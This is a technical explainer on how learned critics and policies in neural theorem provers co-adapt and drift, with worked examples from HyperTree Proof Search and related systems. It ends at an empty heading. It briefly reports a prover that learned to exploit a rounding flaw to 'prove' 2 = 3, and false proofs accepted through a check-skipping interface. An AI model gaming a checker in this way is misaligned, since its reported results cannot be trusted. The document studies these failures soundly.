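# Critic–policy co-adaptation and distribution shift in online training of theorem provers

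## The policy, the critic and the proof checker

A neural theorem prover uses machine-learned models to search for mathematical proofs. It works inside a proof assistant, software such as Lean that lets people write theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks every step. Many of these provers have two learned parts, a policy and a critic. The policy proposes the next step of a proof, and the critic scores how promising an unfinished proof is.

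Training changes both the policy and the critic, and a change in either alters the conditions under which the other works. As the policy improves, it reaches unfinished proofs unlike those the critic learned from, a mismatch called distribution shift. In many systems, the critic then learns from searches guided by its own scores. With this co-adaptation, the critic's scores may rise while the number of finished proofs does not.

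### A proof as a sequence of tactic states

Lean users usually build a proof one command, or tactic, at a time. After each tactic, Lean displays the tactic state, which consists of the available hypotheses and the remaining goals. An early example in *Tactics*, a chapter of Lean's documentation, proves p ∧ q ∧ p ("p, and q, and p") from two hypotheses, hp (p is true) and hq (q is true). The hypotheses stay the same throughout, so tracking the goals is enough to follow the proof.

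| Tactic | Goals that remain | Tactics to go |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | p ∧ q ∧ p | 5 |
| `apply And.intro` | p, and separately q ∧ p | 4 |
| `exact hp` | q ∧ p | 3 |
| `apply And.intro` | q, and separately p | 2 |
| `exact hq` | p | 1 |
| `exact hp` | none | 0 |

The tactic `apply And.intro` splits an "and" goal into its two halves, and `exact` closes a goal with a hypothesis that matches it. If the second command had been `exact hq`, Lean would have returned an error, because `hq` is not a proof of `p`.

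Errors of that kind waste little search because the proof checker reports them at once, but some bad steps produce no error. The same chapter starts from the goal 2 + 3 = 5, which Lean can prove immediately, and applies a tactic called `generalize` that replaces the 3 with an arbitrary number x. Lean accepts the step, but the new goal, 2 + x = 5, cannot be proved because x could be any number. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) describes such dead ends as frequent and contrasts them with chess and Go, where a weak move need not lose the game. A prover can use much of its search budget trying to prove a goal that has become impossible.

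### What each part does

The policy is a language model that takes a tactic state and generates tactics, both as text. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that the set of possible tactics is infinite, because a tactic may contain a mathematical expression that the model has to invent. Provers therefore sample a few candidates. The open-source prover in *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) samples six for each state, runs them in Lean and keeps the ones that execute.

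Proof search repeats this many times and stores the results as a tree or graph of tactic states. When the policy proposes several tactics for one goal, only one has to work, but when a tactic splits a goal into several, the prover has to prove them all. In the searches of Polu and colleagues, one attempt at a theorem could expand 512 states with eight sampled tactics each, or about 4,000 tactics. The search uses the critic to pick which states to expand, usually together with the probabilities that the policy gives to its own tactics.

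A critic's target is the number that training pushes it to output for a given state. Targets differ between systems, and scores from two critics are comparable only if their targets agree. Lample and colleagues use the chance that the prover can prove the goal. Polu and colleagues use the number of tactics in the proof, sorted into eleven bins, with one bin for goals that the search left unproved. Their critic outputs an average over the bins, from 0 (no proof) to 1 (a very short proof). In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) use the length of the longest branch of the remaining proof. For the starting state in the table, the number of tactics is 5, while the longest branch has length 3 (two splits and a closing step).

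The proof checker is the only part that does not learn. Tactics assemble a proof term, a formal object that Lean's small core, the kernel, accepts or rejects. According to *Tactic Proofs* in Lean's reference manual, a faulty tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message, not a wrong proof. This guarantee holds only if the prover submits its proofs to the kernel. Kripner and Straka at first ran their prover through an interface that skipped the kernel's type check and accepted 12 false proofs on a set of competition problems. Exporting every proof as a standalone Lean file removes that loophole. Wang and colleagues use a similar safeguard. When their search marks a theorem as solved, Lean replays the tactics from the beginning and checks the result before the proof counts.

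### Why provers have a critic

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that the reward in theorem proving is typically a plain success signal on completed proofs. A search that is 300 tactics deep in a tree has no completed proof for the checker to verify, so it usually has no reward yet.

Most attempts never produce a proof. After a day of training, the Lean prover of Lample and colleagues had tried each of 327 competition-style statements about 250 times on average and had solved 110. The other 217 had yielded no proof, so the checker had given no indication of which attempts came close. Newer provers fail less often, but still frequently. The model of Wang and colleagues solved 19% of its roughly 25,000 training problems in a single attempt before reinforcement learning and 45% after four stages of it. A critic provides the missing feedback by assigning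 a number to every state.

It is unclear how much the critic's output helps. Wang and colleagues took their trained prover and fixed that output at zero for every state. The prover solved 193 of 244 test problems, compared with 195 with the critic on, and its proofs were about one tactic longer. The effect is small, but they removed the critic only after the policy had learned from searches the critic had guided, so the comparison doesn't measure what the critic contributed during training.

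### Three routes from critic to policy

A critic's errors can reach the policy by three routes, and the danger of drift is quite different in each. In the steering route, the critic guides proof search. In the baseline route, its score is a point of comparison when training raises or lowers the probability of a tactic. In the reward route, training rewards the policy for reaching states that the critic scores highly.

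In the **steering route**, the critic's scores determine which unfinished proofs the search extends. They therefore influence which proofs the prover finds, and the policy learns from those. Suppose a critic gives the impossible goal 2 + x = 5 a score of 0.9. The search works on that goal without success when it might have found a proof elsewhere, and the policy receives no training example from that branch. Over many rounds, the training sample also becomes biased, since it contains only the kinds of proof that the critic's scores led to. But the policy isn't rewarded for the dead end itself, provided that it learns only from finished proofs. If it were also trained to imitate the search's choices inside unfinished proofs, it would learn the critic's mistakes directly. HyperTree Proof Search, REAP and AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level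 formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), all use the steering route and train their policies on proofs (or disproofs) that the search completed. In all three, the policy and critic share some network weights, so training one also changes the other, but this effect is separate from that of the scores.

**The baseline route.** Policy-gradient training lets the policy make attempts and then adjusts the probability of each tactic it used. Write R for the outcome, 1 for a checked proof and 0 otherwise, and V(s) for the critic's score of the state s in which the policy chose the tactic. The adjustment is proportional to

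R − V(s).

If the critic puts the chance of success at 0.2, a success counts as +0.8 and a failure as −0.2. Training therefore reacts strongly to surprises and weakly to what the critic already predicted, which makes learning less noisy. A bad V(s) makes training noisier and slower but doesn't change its average direction. The probabilities of all tactics in a state must add up to 1, so they can't all rise together, and adding the same constant to every outcome in that state cancels out on average. This depends on R coming from the checker. Many policy-gradient methods save time by replacing R with the critic's score of the next state. A tactic then gains probability because it led to a state the critic scores highly, which is also the danger of using the critic's score as a reward.

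In the **reward route**, training uses the critic's score, or an increase in it, as the policy's reward. With the same faulty critic, a policy that turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 2 + x = 5 receives a reward of 0.9 and learns to repeat the step. Errors reinforce themselves more directly here than in the other two routes, because optimisation now searches for states that the critic overrates.

A prover can be rewarded for single steps without a learned critic. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) derives tactic-level rewards from Lean's own feedback and reports steady gains over rewarding the final outcome alone. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tested two hand-written reward formulas, one based on how automated a tactic is and the other on how it changes the number of open goals. Both performed slightly worse than rewarding only success or failure. Counting goals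 is a crude measure of progress, since the correct first tactic in the table above raises the count from one to two. Neither experiment used a learned critic, so they don't test a critic's scores as rewards, but they show that a sensible-looking score for partial progress can be worse than none.

### Expert iteration and online training

Provers of the steering kind learn from their own searches, and they differ in how often the models change. Expert iteration works in separate rounds. The idea comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), where a tree search plays the expert in the board game Hex and a neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate it and then makes the next search stronger. For theorem proving, Polu and colleagues set out a round as follows:

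1. Run proof searches on a set of statements with the current model, which stays fixed.
2. Keep the successful searches.
3. Add their tactics to the policy's training data, and the states they visited to the critic's.
4. Fine-tune the original base model on everything collected so far, and start the next round with the result.

Eight such rounds raised their single-attempt success rate on held-out theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library, from 56.3% to 62.6%. REAP is a current example of the same scheme. Its first four stages each pass over the whole problem set before the model changes. (The search budget doubled from stage to stage as well, so some of the rise from 19% to 45% may come from longer searches.)

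Online training drops the rounds. Searches keep running while a separate process trains the models, and the searchers regularly fetch the newest version, every five minutes in Lample and colleagues' system. The difference from expert iteration is one of degree. Kripner and Straka alternate between collecting 100 new proof steps and updating the network twice, which is expert iteration with very short rounds. REAP's fifth stage also moves to small batches.

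### Stale critics, co-trained critics and drift

Polu and colleagues encountered distribution shift with their first critic, which they trained on searches over Mathlib theorems. The success rate rose from 46.7% to 56.3% on other Mathlib theorems, but only from 28.4% to 28.5% on competition problems. The same training step also gave the policy new proofs to learn from, so the Mathlib gain cannot be attributed to the critic alone. Polu and colleagues attributed the lack of a similar gain on competition problems to the critic's limited transfer. A critic can also transfer poorly when the problems stay the same but the policy changes.

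A **stale critic** is one trained on searches by an earlier policy than the one it now guides or rewards. For example, if the early policy never used `generalize`, every state of the form "2 + something = 5" in the critic's training data would be one easy step from a finished proof, and the critic would learn to score such states highly. If a later policy uses `generalize` and reaches 2 + x = 5, the critic will score that state highly because it looks like the earlier ones, even though it can't be proved. Some staleness is unavoidable in expert iteration, because the critic that guides each round learned from earlier rounds.

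A **co-trained critic** learns repeatedly from the outcomes of searches guided by the current policy and critic. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the hoped-for result as "a cycle of mutual improvement". The cycle can also preserve mistakes. Suppose a critic gives a low score to a goal that has a short proof. The search doesn't explore the goal, so it stays unproved, and the next critic learns to give it a low score again. This could happen in the scheme of Polu and colleagues, who label unproved goals as having infinitely long proofs and acknowledge that some may be provable goals that the search never prioritised. An overrated state should be easier to correct, because the search does visit it and fails, but only if the training data includes that failure. Polu and colleagues leave out searches that found no proof of the theorem, and AlphaProof filters out failed attempts. REAP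 trains its critic only on states from verified proofs, so that critic has to guess the score of a dead end from its resemblance to those states.

**Drift** occurs when the critic's scores for the states a prover reaches rise, but the number of checked proofs does not rise to match. Suppose that in January the states reached on a fixed set of 100 problems have an average score of 0.3, and 30 of the problems end in checked proofs. In March the average score is 0.6. If the prover now solves 60 problems, it has improved, but if it solves only 31, the scores have drifted. Drift may come from the policy moving to states that a stale critic overrates, or from a co-trained critic giving the same states higher scores than before. For critics that predict the number of steps left, a fall in the prediction counts as a rise in the score.

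The proof checker does not prevent any of this, because it only stops false proofs from being accepted. A policy that has learned to reach 2 + x = 5 submits an unfinished proof rather than a false one, so the checker has nothing to reject. Whether training favours such states depends on how it uses the critic's score.

A score can be correct and still not measure what researchers wanted. REAP's critic target counts tactics, and over training the average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2 on problems that the early and late models both solved. Part of the reduction came from each tactic doing more work. The typical tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean took more than three times as long to run it. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a proof can use fewer tactics without needing less computation. The share of test problems solved also rose, from 62.3% to 79.9%,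 so the change was not drift.

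## How HyperTree Proof Search retrains its policy and critic

HyperTree Proof Search (Lample et al., 2022) trains its critic on searches that the critic itself guided. Some of the training targets record what the proof assistant accepted or rejected, while others are averages of the critic's own earlier scores. Following a single search step by step shows which targets are which.

Lample and colleagues ran the algorithm in the proof systems Lean, Metamath and Equations. Metamath's only rule is to substitute expressions for the variables in known theorems. Equations is a small system they built for proving formulas such as cos²(x) + sin²(x) = 1 by elementary rewriting. The search works the same way in all three, apart from a few settings.

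### The hypergraph of goals

The search stores single goals instead of whole tactic states. When a tactic leaves two goals, such as p and q ∧ p in the earlier table, each becomes a separate node that the search can work on independently and reuse if the same goal turns up again. (Two Lean goals sometimes share a blank that a later step has to fill in, such as an unknown number that must satisfy both. The search keeps those goals together.)

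The theorem is the root of the graph. Each tactic is an edge from a goal to the set of subgoals that remain to be proved, which is empty if the tactic closes the goal. Because one edge can lead to several subgoals, the graph is a hypergraph. A proof is a hypertree, a part of the hypergraph that has no cycles, starts at the theorem, has one tactic for each of its goals and ends every branch in an empty set.

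The search starts with only the theorem and repeats three steps (selection, expansion and backup) until it finds a proof or uses up its budget. In training, that budget was between 1,000 and 10,000 expanded goals.

### One pass through the search

**Selection** starts at the theorem and picks one tactic for each goal it reaches. If a tactic leaves several goals, selection continues into all of them, because a proof must solve every one. Each selection therefore produces a partial proof whose remaining goals the search has not yet expanded. The tree search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, instead follows a single line of play to one new position.

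Three numbers decide which tactic t the search picks at a goal g. The prior P(t|g) is the probability that the policy gives to the tactic. The visit count N(g,t) is the number of earlier passes that used it, and W(g,t) is the sum of the values that those passes returned. The average value is therefore Q = W/N. In Lean and Metamath, the search picks the tactic with the highest

Q(g,t) + c · P(t|g) · √(all visits at g) / (1 + N(g,t)).

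The constant c sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks as a tactic collects visits, so the search gradually relies less on the policy's probabilities and more on the average values. A tactic with no visits gets a Q of 0.5. For Equations, the search uses a related rule that also balances Q against the policy's probabilities.

During **expansion**, the policy samples 8, 16, 32 or 48 tactics for each selected leaf goal, and the proof assistant runs them. The search adds the tactics that run without error, and any goals they leave, to the graph. If several tactics leave the same goals, it keeps only one (in Lean, the fastest).

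**Backup** gives each goal expanded in the pass a value of 1 if it is solved, 0 if it is invalid, and the critic's score otherwise. It then works back towards the theorem, setting the value of each earlier goal to the product of the values of the subgoals its chosen tactic produced.

Lample and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. A tactic t₁ reduces the theorem to two goals, g₀ and g₁. The search has already picked a tactic for g₀ that leaves g₂ and g₃, and one for g₁ that leaves g₄. It now expands g₂, g₃ and g₄. One of the new tactics closes g₂, which gets the value 1. The other two goals stay open, and the critic scores g₃ at 0.1 and g₄ at 0.4. The values are then

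- for g₀, 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
- for g₁, 0.4
- for the theorem, 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

The search adds 0.04 to W for t₁ and 1 to its visit count, N. One earlier pass had returned 0.5, so W rises from 0.5 to 0.54, N rises from 1 to 2, and Q, which is W/N, falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

A fall of that size can change which tactic the search selects. Suppose the theorem has two other tactics, t₀ with one visit and a Q of 0.3, and t₂ with no visits. Suppose also that the policy gives t₀, t₁ and t₂ probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and that c is 1. The selection scores before and after the pass are as follows.

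| Tactic | Prior | Q before | Score before | Q after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| t₁ | 0.6 | 0.50 | **0.92** | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| t₂ | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 | **0.85** |

The next pass tries t₂. If the critic had scored g₃ and g₄ at 0.9 each, the pass would have returned 0.81, the score of t₁ would have been 1.00, and the search would have stayed with t₁ whether or not the two goals had proofs.

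The product rule assumes that the chances of proving different goals are independent, an assumption Lample and colleagues make for simplicity. The rule also compounds the critic's errors. If a tactic leaves four goals and the prover has a 0.7 chance of proving each, the product is 0.24. If the critic scores each goal at 0.9 instead, the product is 0.66.

The critic's influence varies from search to search. Lample and colleagues expected the best settings to depend on the theorem and to change as the models improved, so they drew new settings at random for every search, including a constant c between 0.01 and 100. When c is near 0.01, the search makes almost every choice by the average values, many of which come from the critic. As c approaches 100, the policy's probabilities and the visit counts outweigh those values.

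Timothée Lacroix, one of the algorithm's developers, explained in *Paper* (Rute, 2022), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, that the search makes several selections before getting any feedback from the model or the proof assistant. This lets the model process many goals in one batch. To stop all the selections from choosing the same tactics, the search temporarily counts each pending selection as a visit with zero value, which lowers Q along its path until the real value arrives.

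### When a goal counts as invalid

A goal is invalid if the proof assistant rejected every tactic that the policy sampled for it, or if every tactic that did run left at least one invalid goal. An invalid goal may still have a proof, because the definition covers only the tactics that the policy sampled on one occasion.

Suppose a goal is provable, but the proof assistant accepts only one first tactic, and the policy gives that tactic a probability of 10%. With eight independent samples, the search misses it 43% of the time and marks the goal as invalid. With 48 samples, this happens less than 1% of the time. If training raises the tactic's probability to 50%, eight samples miss it only 0.4% of the time. The same goal's label therefore depends on the policy and the number of samples.

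The search deletes every tactic that leads to an invalid goal so that later passes don't explore that goal. A provable goal mislabeled as invalid therefore can't be reached for the rest of that search. The next search for the same theorem starts with an empty graph and samples tactics again.

The opposite error can last longer. The goal 2 + x = 5 from the previous section has no proof, but Lean accepts many tactics for it. The policy could swap the two terms on the left, add 1 to both sides, and continue. The search marks the goal invalid only if all those branches end in goals for which no sampled tactic runs. As long as one branch stays open, the goal counts as unsolved, and the search uses the critic to value the goals below it.

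### The critic's targets

The critic reads a goal and assigns probabilities to two special output words, one for "provable" and one for "unprovable". The probability of "provable" is its score. After each search, the goals in the graph become training examples for the critic according to these rules:

| Goal at the end of the search | Critic target |
|---|---|
| Solved | 1 |
| Invalid | 0 |
| Neither, but visited more often than a set threshold | W/N of the tactic that the selection rule ranks highest |
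| Neither, and visited less often | No training example |

Training pushes the critic's score p towards the target y by minimising −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). If the same goal comes back with different targets, the best score is their average, so a goal that three searches solved and seven marked as invalid should get 0.3. The critic learns how often recent versions of the prover succeeded on a goal with the settings they used, not whether the goal has a proof in principle.

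The rules apply to failed searches as well as successful ones. The critic gets a target of 0 for every goal that turned out to be invalid, even if the search never proved the theorem. This is an advantage over the scheme of Polu and colleagues and over REAP, whose critics don't learn from failed searches. *Teaching AI advanced mathematical reasoning* (2022), Meta AI's own account of the system, describes effort spent on dead ends as wasted, but this is true only for the policy, which learns nothing from them.

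The targets for the remaining goals are less independent of the critic. In the worked example, the only pass through g₁ returned 0.4, the critic's score for g₄. If the search had ended there and a single visit had been enough, the target for g₁ would have been 0.4 too. The critic would have learned to give g₁ the score that it had itself just given to g₄. More generally, every pass adds a product of values to W, so the target for an unsolved goal is

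W/N = (1/N) × the sum, over N passes, of the product of the values at the ends of each pass.

Each end that is neither solved nor invalid contributes a critic score.

Suppose the search has made four passes through a goal's best tactic, each ending in a single goal. One of those goals was invalid and counted as 0, and the critic scored the other three at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The critic's training target for the original goal is the average of these four values, 0.45. If the critic had scored the three goals 0.2 higher, the target would have been 0.6, so three quarters of the increase would have gone into the critic's next training data. In a search that produced no solved or invalid goals, every target would come entirely from earlier critic scores. Reinforcement-learning researchers call training on such estimates bootstrapping. Whether it corrects the critic's errors or preserves them depends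 on how often solved and invalid goals enter the averages.

Lample and colleagues chose not to give every unsolved goal a critic target of 0, because many unsolved goals are provable and the search ran out of budget before proving them. When they tested a target of 0 for all unsolved goals, the system did worse in the Equations environment than it did with no critic.

The last row of the table of targets also affects provable goals that the critic underrates. The search may visit these goals too rarely for them to become training examples, in which case training does not correct their low scores directly. The scores still affect the critic's training because they are used to compute the W of the goals above them.

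The random settings also add some noise. One of them is a discount factor of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1, which is applied with depth during backup. Two searches that reach the same results can therefore give the same unsolved goal different targets. With a factor below 1, the target is also no longer an estimate of the chance of a proof.

Open HTPS, an independent open-source implementation of the algorithm, provides the data needed to measure how much of a critic's training target is new. According to *Otaining Results*, a page of its documentation, each critic example includes the critic's initial score for the goal, the search's estimate, the number of visits and whether the search solved the goal. If the score and the estimate are nearly equal for most unsolved goals, the search has added little information about them. Open HTPS's *HTPS Parameters* also describes an option to back up the critic's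 score even for solved goals, instead of the value 1. Using it would remove one of the few places where a checked result replaces the critic's estimate.

### The policy's training data

The policy learns from pairs of a goal and a tactic. After a successful search, Lample and colleagues look for the smallest proof of the theorem in the graph and keep only the pairs in it. The smallest proof is the one with the fewest steps in Metamath and Equations, and the one that takes the least computing time in Lean. They used time for Lean because its powerful automatic tactics can finish a goal in one slow step, and they worried that a policy trained on short proofs would rely on those tactics and never learn the arguments behind them. The policy trained on the fastest proofs used `rewrite`, which applies a known equation or equivalence, about three times as often as one trained on the shallowest proofs.

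In Equations, the most successful version kept the smallest proof of every solved goal in the graph, not only of the theorem. These proofs were also finished, so the policy's training still raises P(t|g) for tactics that the checker has confirmed as parts of a proof. The calculation uses neither Q nor the critic's score.

Lample and colleagues also tried a method closer to AlphaZero's, in which the policy learned from every goal with enough visits and imitated the search's preferences among tactics. Those preferences depend on Q, so the critic's scores would have affected the policy's targets even for unproved theorems. The method did worse in Metamath and Equations, and they did not adopt it.

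A theorem can come up many times during training, and later searches often improve on the first proof. In Equations, the first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin(x) took 353 steps and the shortest took 69. For cos(2x) = 1 − 2 sin²(x), the number of steps fell from 130 to 27. The policy's training data therefore changes even for theorems the prover has already solved.

Keeping the critic out of the policy's targets protects the policy only if the proof checker is sound. An early version of Equations compared numbers by approximate calculation, and the prover learned to exploit the rounding. It proved 2 = 3 by applying the exponential function to both sides several times, with a change of sign, until both were so close to zero that the computer rounded them to 0. With such tricks, it reached 100% accuracy and could prove any statement. Lample and colleagues fixed the problem by limiting numerical checks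 to fractions, which a computer can compare exactly. In Lean, they had the kernel check the result of every tactic during the search. The false proofs came from a fault in the checker, not the critic, but they show how quickly training can exploit an error in the signal that determines what the policy learns from.

### The training loop

A controller assigns theorems to provers, which search for proofs, while trainers update the model. The main Lean experiments used 200 provers and 32 trainers, each with one graphics processor. The provers work asynchronously, so each one sends off its examples when it finishes a search and starts on another theorem without waiting for the others.

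A policy with random weights would never produce a tactic that runs, so Lample and colleagues first trained the model on the source text of mathematics papers and then trained the policy on existing proofs. For Lean, these came from about 24,000 theorems in Mathlib. They left the critic untrained, which makes its first scores arbitrary, along with the W/N targets that contain them. At that stage, only the targets for solved and invalid goals reliably reflect the prover's results, and the other targets can improve only as the critic learns from those.

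The trainers keep incoming examples in two queues of limited size, one for the policy and one for the critic. When a queue is full, each new example replaces the oldest. The trainers sample uniformly from each queue, regardless of an example's age. If a full queue holds 100,000 examples and 10,000 arrive every minute, the oldest is about ten minutes old.

Each prover fetches the latest model every five minutes, but its training examples lag by longer than that because a search takes time and its results then wait in the queue. The tactics in a proof remain correct examples for the policy even if an older policy found them. Critic targets can become outdated, however. If an older policy failed on a goal that the current policy can prove, the critic keeps learning from a target of 0 for that goal until the example leaves the queue.

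During online training, HyperTree Proof Search also continues to train the policy on the existing proofs from its initial training, so the policy always has some examples that don't depend on its own searches. The critic, however, learns only from searches by recent versions of the prover, and it helped choose which goals those searches visited.

The policy and the critic share all their weights and differ only in the output requested. Lample and colleagues weight all the training tasks equally. Learning to score goals may help the policy, since both tasks require understanding the goal, but bad critic targets can affect the policy through the shared weights as well as through the search. The learning rate stays constant after a short warm-up, rather than decaying as in most training schedules, because the model and its data keep changing.

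*ABEL*, a later paper by Gloeckle, Limperg and colleagues, describes another online training system for theorem proving. The system came close to the leading provers of its time after training on only a few hundred examples.

Outsiders can't easily rerun the original system to record how its critic's scores changed. Lample and colleagues wrote that the training code was tied to their infrastructure and would be difficult to release, and they ran each experiment only once because of the cost. According to Open HTPS, the available part of the original code does not work. Open HTPS's own version covers the search and the extraction of training examples, and leaves the choice of models and the training loop to the user.

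## Theory: critic errors on states outside the training data

A critic can become less accurate while its own weights stay the same. Suppose a critic V learned from one policy's searches and then stays fixed while the policy keeps training. Write V^π(s) for the right answer at state s, which is the chance that the current policy π completes a proof from s within its search budget. Write d_π(s) for how often s comes up among the states that the prover visits. The critic's average error on those states is

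Σ d_π(s) · |V(s) − V^π(s)|, summed over all states s.

Of these three quantities, only V stays fixed. As the policy changes, the prover visits different states, which changes d_π. It also completes proofs from familiar states at a different rate, which changes V^π. Even before the policy changes, the critic's training data may leave out states that every search visits, especially dead ends.

### New states, changed answers and missing dead ends

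A policy that picks up a new tactic reaches states of a kind that the critic has no examples of. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, give a case from optimization theory. The inequality

Σ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ) ≥ 0

holds for all positive numbers uᵢ and vᵢ. A policy that has learned to split sums can rewrite the left side as Σ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ) plus Σ vᵢ. The second sum is clearly positive, but the first may be negative: with a single term and u = v = 1, it equals −1. The split does no harm while both sums stay in one goal. If the prover then tries to show that each sum is at least 0, it has one trivial goal and one impossible goal. A critic trained on searches without such splits has no examples that separate the impossible goal from the many provable inequalities with logarithms in them.

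The correct prediction for an old state can also change, because most critics predict how well a particular prover will do. The critic in GPT-f, the prover from *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), learned to predict whether a goal from a proof search ended up proved. A better policy proves more of the same goals, so predictions that were correct for the earlier policy become too low.

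*QEDCartographer* (2024) describes a prover for the proof assistant Coq that avoids part of this problem. Like HyperTree Proof Search, the prover sets the critic target to 0 if every tactic the policy suggests for a goal returns an error. But its policy stays fixed while the critic learns, so these labels don't go out of date.

A critic trained only on successful proofs, such as REAP's or AlphaProof's, learns how long a proof is if there is one, but nothing about how likely a proof is. QEDCartographer's critic is first trained this way, on proofs written by people. Its target shrinks by a constant factor for each remaining step, so with a factor of 0.9, a goal two steps from the end has a target of 0.9² = 0.81.

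Coq's tactic `exfalso` replaces the current goal with "False", which can be proved only if the hypotheses contradict each other. People normally use the tactic when they have spotted a contradiction, so "False" tends to appear near the end of their proofs, and the critic would learn to give it a score of around 0.81. If a policy uses `exfalso` indiscriminately and only 5% of the resulting goals have a proof, the correct average score for those goals is 0.05 × 0.81, or about 0.04.

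QEDCartographer later adds dead ends to the critic's training data, but only those where every suggested tactic fails. The tactic `simpl`, which simplifies a goal, never returns an error, so a dead end is left out whenever `simpl` is among the suggestions. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a critic for a prover that repeatedly revises a whole proof. The critic learns from pairs of states on a successful path, where the later state should score higher, and from comparisons between the starting state and states from failed attempts. Its training data therefore includes some failures, although a state from a failed attempt may still have been fixable.

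### Errors in both directions

Suppose the policy used to close a certain family of goals 10% of the time and now closes them 70% of the time. The fixed critic still scores them at 0.1. A search that always expands the highest-scoring goal will expand a goal scored at 0.3 before any of them, even if the prover's true chance of closing that goal is only 0.3. The critic's value is wrong by a larger factor when a theorem needs several such goals. Under the product rule of Lample and colleagues, a tactic that leaves three of them has a true value of 0.7³, or about 0.34, and a critic value of 0.1³, or 0.001.

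Scores for familiar goals can also become too high, because training sometimes makes a policy worse at what it could do before. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an existing Lean prover on about 40,000 steps from formalized textbooks on real and convex analysis, and its success rate on optimization problems fell. They attribute the fall to the prover imitating the textbooks' style of tactics, which Lean accepted but which often made no progress. A critic from before the fine-tuning would have kept scoring goals by the old success rate.

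Theory doesn't predict the direction of a critic's error on unfamiliar dead ends. Ordinary training doesn't make a neural network's output low on inputs unlike its training data. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested a learned scorer of partial solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose. Its scores tracked correctness better on the kinds of problem it had trained on than on others, and they became less reliable deeper into a solution. Both findings are consistent with a critic being least reliable where a search goes furthest from known proofs, but the experiment used no proof checker or formal goals.

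Overestimates are also easier to find in the search log than underestimates. The log records how much time went into an overrated dead end, but a provable goal with a low score may get no attempts, so the log contains no sign of the missed proof.

### How search picks out overrated states

A search that expands the highest scores first will favour states that the critic overrates, even if the critic's errors average out to zero. Suppose 32 open states are dead ends for practical purposes, each with a true value of 0.05, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest of 32 such errors is on average 2.07 standard deviations above zero. The expected top score is therefore

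0.05 + 2.07 × 0.15 ≈ 0.36.

A provable state that the critic correctly scores at 0.3 ranks below it. The next table shows the same calculation for other numbers of dead ends.

| Dead ends | Expected top score | Chance that at least one outranks the provable state | Average number that outrank it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 | 32% | 0.4 |
| 32 | 0.36 | 79% | 1.5 |
| 128 | 0.44 | 99.8% | 6 |
| 512 | 0.51 | over 99.9% | 24 |

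More search makes the problem worse because it adds candidates. Each dead end the prover expands produces new states, most of them also dead ends, and the critic may score any of them far too high. The provable state's score stays at 0.3 while the number of states that could outscore it grows.

A stale critic can cause this damage without being optimistic on average. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, the top score among 32 dead ends would be about 0.15, and the chance that any of them outranked the provable state would be about 1 in 100,000. If the policy moves to less familiar states and the critic's errors become three times as large in both directions, the search will select the states that the critic overestimates.

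In practice, the critic's errors are rarely independent, since the states below a dead end tend to resemble it. Suppose a shared error accounts for three quarters of the variance among the 32 states. The expected top score then falls to about 0.21, and at least one dead end outranks the provable state in only about a quarter of cases. But in those cases about six do on average, because the critic overrates the whole family. HyperTree Proof Search averages scores over many passes, which partly cancels independent errors but doesn't remove an error that all the states share.

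Experiments on mathematics written in ordinary prose have found the selection effect. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested a learned scorer that chose among up to 256 partial solutions. The experimenters completed each partial solution several times and counted it as worth keeping if any completion reached the correct answer. They traced the poor results of larger searches to the scorer's failure to select such a partial solution when one was available. A survey, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), calls it "inverse inference scaling" when a wider search lowers performance, and attributes this to a distribution shift between the scorer and the policy.

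This result applies only partly to theorem proving. When solutions are written in ordinary prose, the learned scorer may also choose the final answer, so extra candidates can replace a right answer with a wrong one. In Lean, the proof checker verifies proofs, and a longer search never loses a proof it has already found. However, a growing share of the budget goes to dead ends, so a search that tries more tactics at each state may prove fewer theorems within a fixed budget.

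### From scoring errors to lost proofs

Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, derived a limit on how many proofs scoring errors can cost a simpler kind of prover. It doesn't search: at each state, it takes the tactic with the highest score. If every score is within ε of the truth, the best tactic may score ε too low and a worse one ε too high, so one choice can reduce the chance of a proof by at most 2ε. Adding up these losses over an attempt gives

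best possible success rate − actual success rate ≤ 2 · ε · L,

where L is the average number of steps that the prover takes before it finishes or runs out of budget. With ε = 0.01 and L = 10, the prover's success rate is at most 20 percentage points below the best possible. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing.

A more detailed form of the bound weights each step's error by the share of attempts still unfinished at that step, so errors matter more at depths that more attempts reach. If the best tactic's value exceeds the next best's by more than 2ε, critic errors of at most ε cannot change the prover's choice.

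The bound requires training data that covers the states and tactics among which the prover chooses. Sonoda and colleagues point out that it no longer holds if a new prover leaves that region, and a stale critic has this problem when the policy changes. The theorem gives no estimate of how bad the result will be. It also uses a fixed target, the best achievable chance of a proof from each state, so it leaves out the errors that arise when the prover improves. Real training data comes from an imperfect prover's attempts and only approximates that target.

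### Training on the states the learner visits

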